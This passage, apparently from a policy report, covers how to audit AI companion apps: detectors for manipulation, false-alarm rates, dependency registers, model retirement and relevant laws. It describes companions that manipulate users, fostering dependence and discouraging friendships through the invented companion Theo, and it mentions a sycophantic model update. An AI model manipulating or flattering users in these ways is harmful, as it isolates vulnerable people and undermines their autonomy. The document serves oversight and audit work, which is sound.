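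The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds because the list includes talking about one's private life and treating the companion as if it had its own experiences. These two behaviours made up more than 60% of everything the annotators marked.

The researchers then tested whether open-weight language models could find the same behaviours. For each of 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up did so satisfactorily. No set-up could detect compulsive return or statements that the user no longer needed to talk to other people, the two behaviours that would matter most in a case like Nadia's. The annotators had found only one example of the first and five of the second, so there was little to test the models on.

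This does not yet amount to scoring a month of conversation. The models judged each message with at most five messages of context on either side. Half of the histories with usable dates covered about two and a half hours or less. Nguyen and colleagues scored what users wrote, but people can come to rely heavily on a companion that has done nothing manipulative. To detect manipulation, an auditor would also have to score the companion's messages, for example by recording each time other people came up and whether the reply tended to encourage or discourage the user's relationships with them.

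### Simulated months and randomly assigned designs

Simulated users let an auditor study long relationships without reading anyone's private messages. *HRGuard* (2026) makes a limited start with scripted five-turn conversations, including some where a companion builds dependency, uses fear of abandonment to apply pressure or demands exclusivity. A user simulated over a month would need much more, such as a job, a sister, a series of invitations and a memory of what the companion had said about earlier invitations.

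In such a test, the auditor should judge the companion's replies and be wary of drawing conclusions from the simulated user's behavior. If the simulated Nadia stays at home after three discouraging replies, that may only reflect how easily the auditor's model is swayed by the companion's replies. An auditor could replay the same month with several companions and compare how often each encouraged her to go out.

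A randomised trial can show how a companion's design affects real people. An operator could randomly divide consenting users between two versions that differ in one respect, such as whether most replies end with a question. After a month, researchers would ask how often people had seen friends, how lonely they felt and whether they were content with the time they had spent chatting. Detecting a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570 people in each group (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). The operator shouldn't assign people to a design it expects to be harmful, but it can remove a suspect feature for a random half of the volunteers.

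A trial is useful because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a manipulative message. But a trial alone can't show that a design is manipulative, because a companion might keep people at home simply by being good company. Researchers would need to measure outcomes to learn whether the design harms people, and they would also need to study the conversations to learn how it does so.

### Analysing real conversations at scale

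In the main part of their study, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used *Clio*, a privacy-preserving tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) developed at Anthropic. Language models read and summarise the conversations, so human analysts can see patterns across many of them without reading the originals. A small model first filtered out conversations with no bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical work. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and models then grouped similar cases and described each group.

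Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, most commonly because Claude agreed too readily with something the user already believed. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. These categories overlap with manipulation but aren't identical to it. Many of the users were asking to be told what to do, and a chatbot that obliges may be giving poor help without exploiting anyone.

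The ratings are approximate. In a validation test, the first model discarded just over 10% of the relevant conversations before they could be rated. The larger model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as mild.

The most serious limit here is that the researchers could analyse only single conversations, because privacy restrictions prevented them from following a person from one to the next. If Nadia opened a new chat each evening, her month would have looked like 30 unconnected conversations, most of them unremarkable.

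### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will find 900 manipulative conversations and miss 100. It will also flag 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags will be correct.

Harmless conversations are so much more common than manipulative ones that most of the conversations the detector flags are harmless, even though its error rate on them is small. The table shows how the result changes with the prevalence of manipulation and the false-alarm rate. In every row, the detector catches 90% of manipulative conversations.

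| Manipulative conversations per million | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 200,000 | 1% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 96% |

The last row shows why a detector can do well in a test and badly in use. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and they warn that the results don't estimate precision at natural rates. With that mixture, 96% of the example detector's flags would be correct, compared with 8% on a service where one conversation in a thousand is manipulative.

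An operator therefore shouldn't act on a flag automatically. If it warned every user whose conversation was flagged, more than nine in ten warnings would be wrong, and some would damage relationships that people value. Human reviewers could check the flags first, but at ten minutes each, reviewing 10,890 conversations would take about 1,800 hours, roughly one person's working year, and would expose nearly 10,000 innocent conversations to a stranger.

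A second detector with the same accuracy and entirely independent errors would confirm 810 of the 900 correct flags and only about 100 of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, both detectors would probably misclassify some of the same conversations, such as one with a user writing a novel about a jealous husband, so the improvement would be smaller.

Even the total number of manipulative conversations is hard to estimate. An analyst can use the detector's error rates to estimate that 10,890 flags correspond to 1,000 manipulative conversations. But if she assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% and the true rate is 0.9%, the real number is about 2,100. She would need to measure that rate very precisely, on ordinary conversations from the same service.

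Comparing two designs is a better use of such a detector, because its false alarms should be about equally common in both. If a new version doubled the number of manipulative conversations to 2,000 per million, flags would rise from 10,890 to 11,780 per million. An auditor could detect that difference with about 220,000 independent conversations per version, without having to judge which ones were manipulative. The auditor would still have to check that the increase didn't come from new wording that set off more false alarms.

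### Consent and privacy when a detector reads intimate chats

Researchers can ask people for their conversations, but many will refuse. Nguyen and colleagues took their data from a survey of 303 Replika and Character.AI users, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats. The people with the most painful or embarrassing histories may well be among those who declined. Nguyen's team ran its models on its own computers so that no outside company received the chats, and paraphrased the excerpts it published. Chen and Hiniker interviewed participants before asking for chats, so that participants could get to know the researcher first, and let them choose which excerpts to share. Such care makes consent more meaningful but also gives researchers only a partial view of each relationship.

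When the operator scans conversations, it scans everyone's, including those of people who would have refused. A tool like Clio reduces the risk that an employee will read someone's confessions, but software still has to process every conversation. Accepting a long set of terms would be weak evidence that a user consented to this. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users, who had often become resigned about privacy and kept using their companions despite the risks they saw.

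A system that scans messages for manipulation will probably also record who seems lonely, dependent or easily led. A manipulative model or an unscrupulous advertiser could exploit that information, so the results of a scan can be more dangerous than the scan itself. An operator should therefore delete individual scores as soon as it has added them to the totals, and shouldn't use them to train the companion or to sell anything.

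Following a whole relationship is harder because the software has to link one person's conversations over months. The operator could keep a running count for each user, such as how often replies encouraged or discouraged contact with other people, without storing any extra text. The operator would report only the distribution across all users. Users could also run a detector over their own exported histories and keep the result to themselves, as long as the detector came with a plain warning that most flags are wrong.

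Nobody has a good way to get consent from the people mentioned in these conversations. Nadia can agree to an audit of her chats with Theo, but her sister, whose illness and divorce may come up every week, doesn't know the chats exist. Removing names before the audit would protect her sister from strangers, but probably not from anyone who knows the family.

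## What would make hidden dependencies auditable?

An auditor who finds that Theo's replies have begun to keep Nadia at home still has to work out which part of the service is responsible and who controls it. An auditor here is someone who examines a system against stated criteria and doesn't answer to its operator. To uncover hidden dependencies, she needs a list of the parts the service relies on, a dated history of changes to them, and tests of what happens when a part fails. The tests are necessary because an operator that has never had to replace its model supplier can only guess how that would go.

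### Why no company sees the whole chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that it no longer makes sense to hold one organisation to account for an AI system as if it had built the whole thing. An app developer now typically sends data to another company's computers and gets a result back, so the supplier keeps control of its part after the sale. Each company may know little about others even one or two steps away in the chain. They call this limit the accountability horizon. Faults spread easily across this horizon, so if a rented model is biased, every app built on it inherits the bias, and their developers may not find out until something odd happens.

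The chain can also differ from one message to the next. When a filter passes Nadia's message about feeling hopeless to a more cautious model, a different set of companies may produce the reply. A list of parts therefore has to include those used only occasionally.

Instructions are especially hard to trace. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add standing instructions but can see only its own. An operator's engineers therefore cannot identify all the instructions a model received by reviewing the ones they wrote.

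*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests some reasons why companies further down the supply chain don't learn about risks. Suppliers probably keep this information confidential for commercial reasons, and they may not know they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when two components are combined. For example, a filter that catches blunt statements about self-harm and a new model that tends to phrase things indirectly might each pass all their tests, but the filter could miss much of what that model writes.

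Outsiders can reconstruct some of the chain from public documents. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model makers and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or owns whom from more than 13,000 documents, including news reports, press releases and company blogs, from November 2022 onwards. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations and includes indirect links, such as ByteDance using OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. It seems fairly accurate, since of 50 entries the researchers tried to check by hand, 45 were right in every respect and four couldn't be checked. But about 80% of its relationships rest on a single document, and it leaves out private deals. A small companion app's contract with a filter supplier would rarely make the news.

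### A register for one app

The operator is better placed to write down what it relies on. A dependency register is a list of every part a service needs, with its supplier and what happens without it. Suppose that Theo runs on an invented app, Fernly, which rents its model. Its register might look like this:

| Part | Supplier and version | What relies on it | Notice of withdrawal | Fallback and last test |
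| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Supplier A, November 2025 version | Every reply | 60 days | Supplier A's newer model; never tested with Fernly's characters |
| Standing instructions | Fernly, version 41 | Each character's manner | None, since staff can change them any day | Version 40; restored in June |
| Memory store | Fernly's software on cloud company C | What companions recall | 90 days | Nightly copy elsewhere; restored in May |
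| Safety filter | Company B; underlying model unknown | Spotting users in danger | 30 days | None |
| Payments | Processor D | Subscriptions | 30 days | Second processor; tested in March |
| Money | Subscriptions and one investor | Everything | None | Cash for seven months; no closure plan |

The most useful entries in a record of dependencies are the ones a company may be embarrassed to write, such as "unknown" and "never tested". The policy memo *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) recommends that companies record these "known unknowns". Auditors can then follow up on parts they might otherwise never think to ask about.

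A register contains only what the staff remembered to list, so the auditor should compare it with records kept for other reasons, such as invoices, suppliers' usage reports and a list of the external servers the app contacts.

### Sixty days to replace a model

A notice period of 60 days is realistic. Anthropic's developer page *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least that much warning before it retires a public model. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Requests to a retired model fail. Suppose supplier A works the same way and has just given Fernly notice.

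On day 1, Fernly gets an email because it rents the model directly. Anthropic advises customers who use a cloud platform to check the dates that apply to them rather than rely on an email. An engineer at Fernly opens the register and sees that every reply depends on this model and that nobody has tested the fallback.

On day 3, the engineer downloads a usage report from the supplier, which breaks down Fernly's use by access key and model. One key isn't in the register. It belongs to a program that condenses each day's conversations into notes for the memory store, and the person who wrote it has since left. If nobody had found this program, it would have caused the worse failure. Losing the model behind the replies would silence every companion on day 60, and Fernly would notice within minutes. The note-writing program would stop without any visible error, and Theo would keep chatting but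 retain nothing from later conversations.

On day 5, the engineer points a test account at the newer model, and every request fails. Fernly had made its characters playful by raising the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Anthropic's recent models reject unusual values for this setting, as does supplier A's newer model. Without the setting, the replies come through but Theo sounds flat, so the staff rewrite his instructions. Users will get a new model and new instructions on the same day, which will make any later complaint harder to trace.

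On day 10, Fernly asks company B what its filter runs on. Company B says it uses supplier A's old model, which it rents through a cloud platform that sets its own retirement date. So the filter will fail too, but on a different day. Fernly's engineers check what their software does when the filter doesn't respond, and find that it sends the reply unchecked.

Between days 11 and 60, while both models are running, Fernly can run the same probe set on each and compare the replies. It should save plenty of replies from the old model, because it can't collect more after day 60. Fernly also has to tell its users. If it waits until day 30 to be sure of its plans, they get half the notice that Fernly got.

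The register alone would have led Fernly to test the fallback, but it had no entry for the note-writing program and listed the filter's model as "unknown". Fernly found the missing information by checking the register against the supplier's records and asking company B directly.

### When rival apps share a supplier

Supplier A's notice may affect other companion apps as well, and Fernly's register can't show how many. Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index. They take each firm's market share as a percentage, square it, and add up the results:

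*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is close to zero for a market of many tiny firms and reaches 100², or 10,000, for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms more weight.

Suppose five companion apps each have 20% of users. The index is 5 × 20², or 2,000. If four of them rent their model from supplier A and the fifth rents from someone else, the suppliers' shares are 80% and 20%, and the index at the model layer is 6,400 + 400, or 6,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is five for the apps but only about one and a half for the models behind them. If both suppliers rented their computers from the same cloud company, the index at that layer would be 10,000, and an outage at that company could take down both the app a user left and the competitor they switched to.

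When supplier A retires its model, the same 60-day period begins for 80% of users. None of the five companies could work this out from its own contracts, so somebody would have to collect all five registers. Missing entries make the index very uncertain. If three apps name supplier A and two don't answer, it could be anywhere from 4,400 to 10,000.

Cen and colleagues calculate the index for the AI industry and get 540 for computing hardware and 360 for models, on the scale used here. These figures can't be compared with the 6,800 because they are based on reported relationships between companies, not on customers or revenue. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would give higher figures. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The number of equal-sized firms implied by the index also rose, which would mean that concentration fell on that measure.

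The index also leaves out how hard it is to switch suppliers. A single supplier that every app could replace in a day may be less worrying than three that would each take six months to replace.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials does a similar job to a register, but while operators can keep a register in any form they like, a bill of materials follows a standard format that other companies' software can read. Software companies adopted the idea from manufacturing to track the outside code in their products. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), two widely used formats are SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both can now describe models and datasets. If researchers discovered that someone had tampered with a popular dataset, a company with a bill of materials for each of its products could quickly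 search for the ones affected.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what a bill of materials for AI should include. It has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. No element is specifically for standing instructions, and filters appear only as an example of a security measure. Fernly could fill in all 50 and still leave out the text that makes Theo affectionate. These gaps are understandable in a list meant to improve cybersecurity, but an auditor of companions would need to add instructions, filter settings and the rules for selecting memories.

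A bill of materials may also contain little information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every bill earned the 20 points for required fields, which include the version number of the format. Documentation of the model itself, such as its training data and limitations, averaged only about 20% complete. Nearly every bill had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description. A program compiled these bills from public pages, so the models' makers may know a good deal more than the bills contain. Better tools would help a little, but they can't fill in what a maker hasn't written down. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) offer one in *AIGen* because they found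 few that could produce bills in the current SPDX format.

A bill of materials normally lists a product's direct ingredients. *Model Maps* (2026) proposes tracing a model's whole ancestry, including the models and data behind the models it came from. This would matter if a flaw in a filter like company B's had entered two generations earlier. But even a complete ancestry would describe only what a system is made of. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a bill of materials can't fully capture how a system is behaving at a particular moment.

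### Change logs and preserved versions

An auditor needs dates to find out what has changed. Anthropic's page for developers is a reasonable template because it lists each retirement since 2024 with the dates of notice and retirement and a suggested replacement. It covers models and the settings developers can send with a request. A companion's log would also have to cover instructions, filters and their thresholds, and the rules for selecting memories. Each entry should record how many users received the change and which other changes were released with it, because changes can interact, as they seem to have done in the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

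An operator can make such a log checkable without revealing confidential instructions by publishing a hash of them, a short code calculated from the text with a standard formula. Changing a single comma produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Outsiders could see that Theo's instructions had changed on 4 May. If Fernly later showed an auditor the instructions, the auditor could recalculate the code and confirm that they were the ones Fernly had logged. She would still need other evidence that the app had used them.

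Fernly can't do this for its model, because it rents the model and doesn't have the file. It has only the supplier's name for the version, which may not always refer to the same model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists proving which model version a service is running as an open problem. The cheap daily tests for a changed model are a partial substitute. If one of them raises an alarm on 4 May and the log has no entry for that day, the auditor can ask about that date, although the alarm may be false.

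An auditor can learn from a log that the model changed, but needs the old version to measure the difference. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Preserving a model is much cheaper than keeping it available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number. The company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but has kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. It hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

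For an audit, the supplier would need to restart the old model for only a week. To reproduce last year's Theo, the auditor would also need the instructions, filter settings and memory rules from the same date, which Fernly holds. So both companies have to preserve their parts. Anthropic's commitment covers only the model, and it would lapse if the company closed, which is when users of its models might most want them preserved.

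### Incident records and closing drills

When a companion does something alarming, some of the evidence disappears almost immediately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence first, and note that systems rarely save the full text a model received before replying. For a companion, this text would be the most useful evidence, because it contains the instructions and the memories the software selected. When a user reports a frightening reply, Fernly should save that text at once, along with the filter's scores and the version number of every part.

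Incident records leave out harm that nobody reports. They also make careful operators look bad, since an operator that logs every complaint will have a longer list than one that ignores them. An auditor should therefore check how the operator handled a sample of complaints and give little weight to the total.

Plans for export and closure are worth little until somebody tries them. To test an export, the auditor could set up an account with ten known facts, move it to another service and ask the new companion about each one. If it recalls only four, users should know before they need to leave. The auditor still wouldn't know from this test whether Nadia would recognise the new companion as Theo.

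In a closing drill, staff act as if the service had to close and check whether they can notify everyone, handle a million exports in one week and keep old chats readable. They also need to know who would pay. At Character.AI's computing costs of about $6 million a month, running the service through a 60-day notice period would cost about $12 million, which the company would have to set aside where creditors couldn't reach it.

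### What each level of access can establish

The access an operator grants determines how much of this an auditor can check. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send messages and read replies, from white-box access to the inside of the model and "outside-the-box" access to code, data and documents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add grey-box access, which covers logs and instructions but not the model's weights. A company that rents a model usually has only grey-box access itself.

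| Access | What an auditor can establish | What she still can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing | How the companion replies now, whether this has changed since the last test, and whether exports work | Which part changed, and why |
| Logs and instructions | What the model received before a reply, which versions were running, and when a part failed | Why the model responded to that text as it did, and anything the operator didn't record |
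| Internal documents and interviews | Suppliers, contracts, cash, known problems, and the reasons for a change | Whether the service really works as the documents describe |
| Model weights | Whether two versions are identical, and how a trait differs inside them | Anything about the instructions, memory, filters or finances around the model |

Of these kinds of access, the weights are probably the least useful for finding hidden dependencies. An auditor who had supplier A's weights would learn nothing from them about Fernly's forgotten program or its seven months of cash. She would learn far more from logs and documents, and could use outside tests to check that they were true. Outside testing is also useful because, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes, outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not come up in a company's controlled tests.

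An audit soon goes out of date, whatever the level of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A finding about how Theo responds to talk of suicide should therefore name the model, instructions and filter settings, and lapse when Fernly changes any of them.

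### Trade secrets and private chats

Companies will object that much of this information is secret. Friedman and Leiserson say that many of the largest model suppliers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets. These entries will therefore often be blank for the most widely used models, and recording them as known unknowns doesn't supply the missing information.

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to avoid publication than to avoid an audit. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and possible buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Much of a register would be of little use to competitors anyway. But it might help an attacker choose a supplier to target, which is a reason to give the auditor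 the full register and publish a shorter one.

Users' privacy is less of an obstacle here than in the search for manipulation. Registers, change logs and closure plans contain no conversations, and auditors can try out exports with test accounts. Incident records are the exception, because the text the model received may include a user's most private memories. Fernly could keep version numbers and filter scores for every incident, and save the text only if the user agreed. But in the worst cases, where the user has died, the text would be lost as evidence unless the family could agree on the user's behalf.

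### Who pays the auditor, and who acts on the findings

An operator that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, set standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is for operators to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to appoint the auditors it pays for. At one cent per user per month, a service with 12 million users would contribute $1.44 million a year. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but their proposals would also restrict those organisations.

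Getting anyone to act on an audit's findings is harder. Fernly's register had "never tested" beside its most important part for months, and everyone who opened the file could see it. Where several companies are involved, each can also leave the problem to another. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes systems that are documented in one country, trained in another and affect children in a third, where "each actor can truthfully say the obligation belongs to someone else".

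Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. Publishing a register provides only the explanation. To add consequences, a regulator could require a named person to answer for each entry, treat any fallback untested for six months as a failure, and set a deadline for telling users that runs from the day a supplier gives notice. An operator that missed the deadline might have to pay a fine or stop accepting new users until it had a working fallback.

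## What do current laws let outsiders inspect?

The auditor who examined Fernly could read its register and logs only because Fernly let her. Most laws on companion services set rules for operators, such as requiring them to remind a child that the companion is an AI, but few give anyone outside the company a right to check whether operators comply. Without such a right, a duty to avoid manipulating people depends heavily on the operator's honesty. For each law, then, we need to know who may inspect the service, which layer they may inspect, and whether they may do so before anyone gets hurt.

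### Twelve state laws

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and that those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties towards minors, generally including reasonable measures against sexual content and against emotional manipulation and dependency.

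Outsiders can check compliance with some of these duties much more easily than others. Washington will require operators to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human, and a journalist could quickly test that by asking it. Connecticut will forbid companies to offer minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, so a regulator could use replies to a test account as evidence without finding a child who received one. But most of the laws require "reasonable measures", and to judge those a regulator has to know what the operator tried, which usually means seeing internal records. Oregon's operators must draw on clinical best practice in deciding how a companion responds to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Outsiders can test how the companion responds, but they can't tell from the response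 whether a clinician helped design it.

Some laws require operators to publish their crisis protocols. None of the duties that Tobey and colleagues find across the states gives researchers or regulators routine access to instructions, conversations or models. State attorneys general generally have a strong power to demand documents, but only when they suspect a breach of consumer law.

### California's yearly report

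California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which came into force in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. A system qualifies if it gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The law exempts bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general assistant like ChatGPT therefore seems to fall within the law, which matters because most people with AI companions use a general assistant.

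Operators already have to publish details of their protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From 1 July 2027 they must also report three things every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

- how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- their protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

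The office will post data from the reports on its website. The reports may contain only the listed information, and nothing that identifies a user. This protects privacy, but an operator who wanted to add the number of users or the filter's error rate would have to publish them elsewhere.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret without those figures. Suppose two apps each have 10,000 conversations a year in which someone expresses suicidal thoughts. The first app's filter catches 9,000 and also wrongly flags 6,000 song lyrics and dark jokes, so the company reports 15,000 referrals. The second app's filter catches 3,000 and wrongly flags 500, so its company reports 3,500. A reader of the office's website could easily conclude that the second app was safer, though it missed 7,000 of these conversations and the first missed 1,000.

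To tell the two apps apart, the office would need to know how many cases each filter missed, perhaps from a human check of the conversations it let through. The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, which might encourage such checks, but it doesn't require them to report the results. (Tobey and colleagues mention this requirement only in Hawaii's law, but California's has it too.) The law also doesn't give the office any power to examine an operator's records.

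The reports will be more useful for following one app over time. If an app's referrals halved while its audience stayed the same, the office would have good reason to ask whether somebody had changed the filter. But it might have to wait a long time to see the drop, because a filter that failed in January 2027 would first affect the figures operators report in 2028.

An earlier version of the bill would have required regular audits by independent third parties and banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. An industry coalition led by TechNet opposed the bill at that stage, while Common Sense Media and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported it. The final law contains neither the audits nor the ban.

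It does let someone injured by a violation sue for a court order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The court can make the company hand over instructions, logs and internal emails, so the injured person's lawyers may see almost every layer of the service. But this happens only after an injury, and courts often let companies keep this material confidential.

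### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The FTC can make companies answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which it said allows wide-ranging studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) says the agency wanted to know how the companies evaluate the safety of their chatbots "when acting as companions" and how they limit the chatbots' use. A law firm's summary, Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*, adds that the FTC asked how the companies make money from users' interactions and how they process what users type.

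These questions cover layers that the state laws hardly touch, including where the money comes from. The FTC could also ask them without waiting for a particular injury. Of all the American measures, this is the closest to an infrastructural inversion, because officials chose to examine services that were still running. But they did so once, for seven companies, and Luka, which runs Replika, was not among them. The companies also write the answers, and an order to provide information does not let an investigator test the model.

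The public will see only what the FTC publishes, and that can take years. The agency used the same power in December 2020 to study social media and video companies, and its staff published their report in September 2024. If the companion study takes as long, its report will appear in mid-2029 and describe models that the companies will probably have retired by then.

The FTC's civil subpoenas of October 2026 serve a different purpose, which is to help the agency gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported for Axios that the agency had sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives further details from the Axios story, most of which came from one person familiar with the matter. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered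 documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make executives testify.

The FTC may now see internal records from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose general assistants many people use for companionship. It requested them because of a run of AI safety incidents, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* connects the subpoenas with public concern about the most advanced models. Investigators might find evidence about emotional reliance in those records, though they don't seem to be looking for it. Material from such an investigation normally stays confidential unless the agency brings a case.

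### China's rules on dependence and endings

China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction through a simulated human personality. Yuan and colleagues summarise the main duties: operators may not induce emotional dependence or offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they must intervene when a user appears to be at risk. The Measures also set rules on copying data and require operators to give notice before a service ends and provide a way to appeal.

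The duty to let users copy their data is the most useful of these to ordinary users, who can read the record of a relationship while the companion is still available. It doesn't cover the instructions or the model. Notice of a closure gives people time to act, but a notice can be as vague as Doubao's, and the Measures let companies decide how to withdraw a feature.

Outsiders will find the ban on inducing dependence much harder to check. A user can see that Theo pleads with her to stay. To show that the operator induced her dependence, someone would probably need Theo's instructions, the ratings the company used in training, and his replies to many other users. An appeal channel might get one person's account restored, but it wouldn't give outsiders access to any of those records.

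China's 2023 rules on generative AI let officials inspect more. Services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the state. Inspectors can also ask a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Officials therefore have access to the model layer before and during use, much earlier than most American regulators would. However, the public doesn't see the results of the assessments, which focus heavily on forbidden political content and have little to do with whether a companion discourages people from seeing their friends.

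### The EU's AI Act

The EU has no legal framework specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) explain in a note for the European Parliament's research service. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may each apply to them.

Many chatbots fall into the AI Act's limited-risk category, which requires only that people know they are dealing with a machine (Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*). But since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain practices for every AI system. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances.

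*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards in this area "feeble". Applying Article 5 to Nadia's month shows why. A regulator would have to connect nine kind messages with a manipulative technique, then show that they impaired her ability to decide, that she would otherwise have gone out, and that staying in was likely to harm her significantly. An auditor, however, could call Theo's replies manipulative without proving any harm.

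The Act lets the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, demand documentation about a general-purpose model and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself. Companies that make such models must also inform businesses that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. A European Fernly could use this to learn something about supplier A's model, but it wouldn't learn what company B's filter runs on. Users and independent researchers get neither right. By the summer of 2026, the EU had finalised amendments to the Act in the Digital Omnibus on AI (Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*), but the main delays in that package concern high-risk systems rather than the ban on manipulation.

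Even an authority with strong powers needs some reason to use them. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* predicts that EU rules will be difficult to enforce because many harms from companions happen in private conversations and affect users unevenly. For example, Theo told Nadia in a private chat that big groups wear her out.

The GDPR gives users a right to see their own data. Nadia could ask Fernly for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which should include the notes in its memory store. She might find a note that she dislikes parties and realise why Theo keeps bringing it up. Data protection authorities can also investigate companies, as Italy's did with Replika. But their job is to check how a company handles personal data, and a companion can manipulate people using data that is held lawfully.

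### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives independent researchers the strongest access rights of any of these regimes. Under Article 40, approved researchers can obtain data that very large online platforms and search engines don't publish. They apply through a national regulator and don't have to wait for a scandal to do so. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study systemic risks, such as risks to minors. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. Applications for non-public data opened in October 2025.

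The largest platforms have other duties that would suit companions well. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that these platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks to minors under Articles 34 and 35. They must also pay for an independent audit every year.

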